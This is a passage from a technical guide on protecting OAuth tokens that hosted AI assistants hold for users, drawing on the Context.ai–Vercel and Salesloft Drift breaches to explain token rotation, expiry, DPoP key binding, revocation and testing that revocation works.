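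A vendor could also have its agent sign only where the benefit is clear. Ana loses little if the agent signs at invoices.example, which already has her name and bank details. When the agent compares paper prices on public websites, it can leave the signature out because there is no account to protect.

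## Storing, limiting and revoking access held on a vendor's servers

The vendor of a hosted assistant keeps users' refresh tokens and remote browser sessions on its servers, so an attacker who breaks in once can reach every user's connected accounts. Attackers have stolen tokens from two vendors of AI products and used them against the vendors' users.

### From Context.ai to Vercel

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's AI agents built presentations and spreadsheets, and users could let them act in other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder got into the company's Amazon cloud environment in March 2026. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut the environment down, but a shutdown doesn't revoke OAuth tokens that have already been copied. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that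 the intruder had probably also taken some users' tokens before the shutdown.

One of these tokens apparently came from an employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but the employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed such broad permissions.

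According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, then into one of Vercel's internal environments. There the attacker decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings in which developers often store API keys and database passwords.

The attacker read variables that customers hadn't marked as "sensitive". Many of these can still contain working credentials, so Vercel told customers to replace them. It first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft and other companies confirmed that nobody had tampered with the code packages Vercel publishes. VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* (2026) reports that, as of 24 April, Vercel had no evidence of access to the sensitive variables.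 Context.ai's product for companies, which runs in the customers' own environments, wasn't affected. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

The two statements don't explain how the intruder got into Context.ai. The security company Trend Micro traces the break-in to an infection in about February 2026 with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals credentials. An earlier version of its analysis put the start around June 2024. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* adds that the malware came with a cheat for the game Roblox that a Context.ai employee had downloaded. Neither of the two statements confirms this.

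The companies also don't explain how a token led to control of a whole Workspace account. A token normally gives access to data and doesn't let its holder log in. A thief who could read the employee's mail might have used password-reset links, but that is a guess. The claim about Vercel's settings comes only from Context.ai, which had an interest in sharing the blame.

### The Drift theft of 2025

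Salesloft, a maker of sales software, had a similar break-in a year earlier. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, attackers had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They then entered the Amazon environment of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, and took the tokens that connected Drift to customers' other software. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft managed deployment secrets in GitHub, so breaking into GitHub also exposed the Amazon environment.

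Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that, from 8 to 18 August, the attackers exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for more passwords and keys. Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

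Drift's genuine traffic came from a known list of network addresses, but the stolen tokens also worked from other addresses, including those of the anonymity network Tor. If Salesforce had accepted the tokens only from the listed addresses, the thieves would have had to send their requests through Drift's servers.

### Limits that don't need a key

Limiting access tokens to one hour helps only if a thief can't renew them. In the Drift case, the attackers also took refresh tokens. Context.ai doesn't say which kind it lost, so shorter-lived access tokens might not have helped there.

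Rotating refresh tokens helps the authorization server detect theft. Each time the client uses its refresh token, the server issues a new one and invalidates the old one. If a thief and the assistant both use the same token, the second attempt fails because the token is no longer valid. The server can't tell which is the thief, so it revokes the active refresh token, and Ana has to connect the assistant again. In its January 2025 security advice, the IETF requires public clients' refresh tokens to be either rotated or bound to a key. For confidential clients such as Ana's assistant, it relies on the existing rule that only the client that received a refresh token may use it.

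Rotation can detect a stolen token only while the genuine client keeps refreshing. After Context.ai shut its servers down, its software presumably stopped refreshing, so a thief could have renewed a stolen token without rotation revealing the theft. A vendor that shuts down a product should therefore revoke its users' tokens before turning off the servers.

The IETF also advises servers to expire refresh tokens that a client hasn't used for some time. This removes the access granted by people who tried an assistant once and forgot about it. It would have helped at Vercel if the employee had stopped using the Office Suite well before March, but neither company says this happened. The token has to expire before it is stolen, because a thief's use also counts as activity and keeps it from expiring.

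A vendor can limit how many accounts a thief can reach by storing different customers' tokens separately, under different encryption keys, but this doesn't help if one administrator's password opens every store. Context.ai's product for companies runs inside each customer's environment, which separates customers further. Ana would have to run the assistant herself to get the same protection.

If Context.ai's account is correct, the surest defence at Vercel would have been for an administrator to limit third-party apps. The employee couldn't then have connected the work account to an unapproved app, so there would have been no token to steal. Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage, though a token that could read mail might still have been enough for the attacker.

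### Binding a token to a key

DPoP ties an access token to a key pair, so that a copied token doesn't work by itself. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define the steps, which look like this for Ana's assistant:

1. The assistant creates a key pair and keeps the private key apart from the stored tokens.
2. When it redeems Ana's code, it attaches a proof, a small JWT that contains the public key and carries a signature made with the private key.
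3. The authorization server verifies the signature and issues an access token tied to a hash of the public key.
4. For every request to the MCP server, the assistant signs a new proof that also contains a hash of the access token.
5. The MCP server verifies the proof and checks that its public key matches the hash tied to the token. If either check fails, it refuses the request.

A request then has two parts, the token and the proof:

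```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: invoices.example
Authorization: DPoP (the access token)
DPoP: (the signed proof)
```

Before encoding and signing, the proof looks like this:

```
Header:
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": (the assistant's public key)
}

Body:
{
  "jti": "p-61c8",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://invoices.example/mcp",
  "iat": 1796817600,
  "ath": (a hash of the access token)
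}
```

The fields `htm` and `htu` tie the proof to one method and one address, and `iat` lets the server reject old proofs. The proof doesn't cover the request body. In MCP, calls to different tools go to the same address with the same method, so someone who intercepts the token and a proof for reading an invoice could reuse both within seconds to send an invoice. To prevent this, the server should remember each `jti` value and accept it only once.

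Key binding fails if a thief steals both the token and the private key, because he can then sign proofs anywhere. The vendor can keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data on request but doesn't release the key. A thief who controls the assistant's server can still ask the module to sign, but only until the vendor locks him out. Before then, he could sign proofs with future dates to use later. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain an unpredictable value that the service recently supplied. Without such a value, the prepared proofs work at most until the access token expires.

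DPoP also doesn't bind the refresh tokens of confidential clients, because the authorization server already requires those clients to authenticate. A thief with Ana's refresh token and the assistant's client credentials can therefore generate a new DPoP key and get access tokens tied to it. For a hosted assistant, protecting the key that authenticates the client is more important than protecting the DPoP key. If the vendor instead authenticates with a shared secret and stores it in the same database as the refresh tokens, DPoP adds little protection against theft of that database.

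### What a thief gets from 50,000 accounts

Suppose a vendor holds tokens for 50,000 connected accounts. Access tokens last one hour. Refresh tokens last 90 days from the user's consent and have 45 days left on average. The assistant refreshes the access tokens for 40,000 accounts every hour, so those tokens have half an hour left on average. It hasn't used the other 10,000 accounts for over 30 days, and each has only a refresh token. A thief copies the token store once, then loses access to the vendor's systems, and nobody revokes anything by hand.

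The last column measures exposure in account-hours, each of which is one hour of the thief having access to one account. Unless a row mentions a key, the thief also has any credentials needed to use the refresh tokens.

| Defence | Accounts exposed | Longest access | Account-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour access tokens only | 50,000 | 90 days | 54,000,000 |
| Expiry after 30 days without use | 40,000 | 90 days | 43,200,000 |
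| Ten separate stores, of which the thief reaches one | 5,000 | 90 days | 5,400,000 |
| Rotation | 50,000 | 2 hours for accounts in use, 60 days for idle ones | 10,860,000 |
| Rotation and expiry after 30 days | 40,000 | 2 hours | 60,000 |
| Refreshing requires a client key the thief doesn't have | 40,000 | 1 hour | 20,000 |
| The same, with five-minute access tokens | 40,000 | 5 minutes | 1,667 |
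| Client key and DPoP key, both out of the thief's reach | 0 | None | 0 |
| Client key and DPoP key, but the thief copies both | 50,000 | 90 days | 54,000,000 |

Short access tokens barely reduce the exposure in the first row, but they cut it by a factor of 12 when the thief can't refresh. With rotation, nearly all the remaining exposure comes from idle accounts, because the assistant never returns to them and the theft goes undetected. The two-hour limit for active accounts assumes that the thief refreshes just before the assistant does and then uses his last access token until it expires. If he tries every account, rotation also forces 40,000 users to reconnect.

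The table doesn't apply to a thief who stays inside the vendor's systems, because he can read new tokens as they arrive or have the assistant make requests for him. Detection then matters more than token lifetimes. In the Drift case, 12 days passed between the first known misuse and the revocation of the Salesforce tokens. If the services here revoked everything after 12 days, the first row would fall to at most about 14.4 million account-hours.

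### Who can switch off what

| Who | What they can switch off | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | The assistant's grant, in her account settings at invoices.example | Access tokens that haven't expired, and tasks already running |
| invoices.example | One grant, every token of one client, or the whole integration | The vendor's copies of data it has already read |
| The vendor | The assistant's tasks, its stored tokens and its client keys | API keys that users created at the service and pasted in |
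| Ana's employer | The app for all company accounts, and new tokens that depend on its identity provider | Connections from personal accounts or outside the identity provider |

Ana should revoke the assistant's access at invoices.example and not only in the assistant's own settings, because a dishonest vendor may ignore her request and a compromised one may be unable to carry it out. Changing her password may not be enough, because the IETF allows servers to revoke refresh tokens after a password change but doesn't require them to. If the assistant also uses a remote browser, she has to end that session separately.

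A service can cut off a client's access for all users at once. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Google revoked the Drift Email application's tokens and disabled its connection to Workspace.

The vendor can replace its client keys. Salesloft reports that this invalidated all affected OAuth tokens, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those themselves. Replacing a key doesn't always cancel tokens. A confidential client can change its credentials and keep its refresh tokens, which Fett and colleagues consider an advantage. Once any cached copies of the old key expire, a thief who has that key can't refresh tokens, while the genuine assistant keeps working.

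An employer can find a specific app and revoke its access. Vercel published the client identifier of the compromised app, and BeyondMachines' *Vercel Discloses Internal System Breach Following Third-Party OAuth Compromise* advised administrators to search for it in Google's admin console, revoke its access and replace any exposed secrets. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a broader measure, in which an identity provider asks a service to revoke all of an employee's tokens. The service must cancel the refresh tokens and have the employee log in again before it issues new ones. Parecki recommends cancelling access tokens too, but doesn't require it because some services can't. The service's reply confirms only that revocation has begun.

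### Revoking the assistant's access

Suppose the vendor of assistant.example discovers that someone has copied Ana's tokens. Its response could go like this:

1. The vendor pauses her assistant, cancels queued tasks and closes open connections to invoices.example.
2. It asks the authorization server to revoke her refresh token, and tells invoices.example about the theft so that the service can act even if the vendor's systems aren't trustworthy.
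3. invoices.example blocks the access tokens from the same grant, or waits for them to expire.
4. Both companies look for access that the assistant passed on or created, such as another agent's token, an API key, a scheduled export or a new user, and cancel it.
5. The vendor replaces any client key the thief could have copied.
6. Ana replaces passwords and keys that appeared in the data the thief could read. Vercel warns customers that deleting a project or an account doesn't make its exposed secrets safe.

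Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, define the request for the second step:

```
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: invoices.example

token=(Ana's refresh token)
&token_type_hint=refresh_token
&client_assertion=(the assistant's signed proof of its identity)
```

The server authenticates the assistant, checks that the token belongs to it and revokes the token. If the server can revoke access tokens, it should also revoke those from the same grant. It replies with status code 200 even if the token was already invalid, so a vendor that sends the wrong string by mistake also gets a 200 while Ana's real token still works. Status code 503 means the token may still be valid, and the vendor should try again.

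How soon the access token stops working depends on its type. Some services look up each token at the authorization server, so they can refuse it as soon as the server cancels it. Others check only the signature and expiry time of a self-contained token, so they accept it until it expires unless they also receive a list of cancelled tokens.

Cancelling a token doesn't necessarily stop a task the service has already accepted. If the assistant started an export of all Ana's invoices, the export may finish after the token stops working. The service can check Ana's permission again before it releases the file or takes any step it can't undo. Nobody can recall an invoice that the assistant has already emailed.

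Under the token exchange standard from Jones and colleagues, revocation doesn't automatically cancel tokens that the assistant passed to other agents, so the specialist at reconcile.example could keep reading invoices for up to ten minutes. invoices.example can cancel those tokens too only if it records which grant each one came from. Revocation also doesn't delete invoices the specialist has already downloaded.

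### Testing that it worked

Lane (2026), in *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, summarizes a way to test revocation by Michał Piszczek, who measures the time from the decision to revoke until the last route to the data stops working. For invoices.example, the test could use an account with invented invoices:

1. Connect the assistant, start a long export, open a lasting connection and pass a token to a second agent.
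2. Send a harmless read request every second through each server and region that accepts the token.
3. Revoke the grant and note the time.
4. Continue sending requests until every route refuses them.
5. Try to use the old refresh token, the second agent's token and any API key the assistant created.
6. Check whether the connection closed and the export stopped.

Piszczek then repeats the test under worse conditions, such as a delayed or lost revocation message, a restarted server, a wrong clock, or a list of cancelled tokens that is offline. The slowest route matters more than the average, because an attacker needs only one that still works. If one server out of twenty accepts the token for 15 minutes and the others refuse it within a second, an attacker can use it for 15 minutes even though the average is about 46 seconds.

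At 100 accepted actions a second, an agent could complete 90,000 actions in 15 minutes. If invoices.example can't make its slowest server respond faster, it can issue access tokens that expire sooner or limit how many actions it accepts per minute. A limit of ten a minute would reduce the 90,000 to 150.
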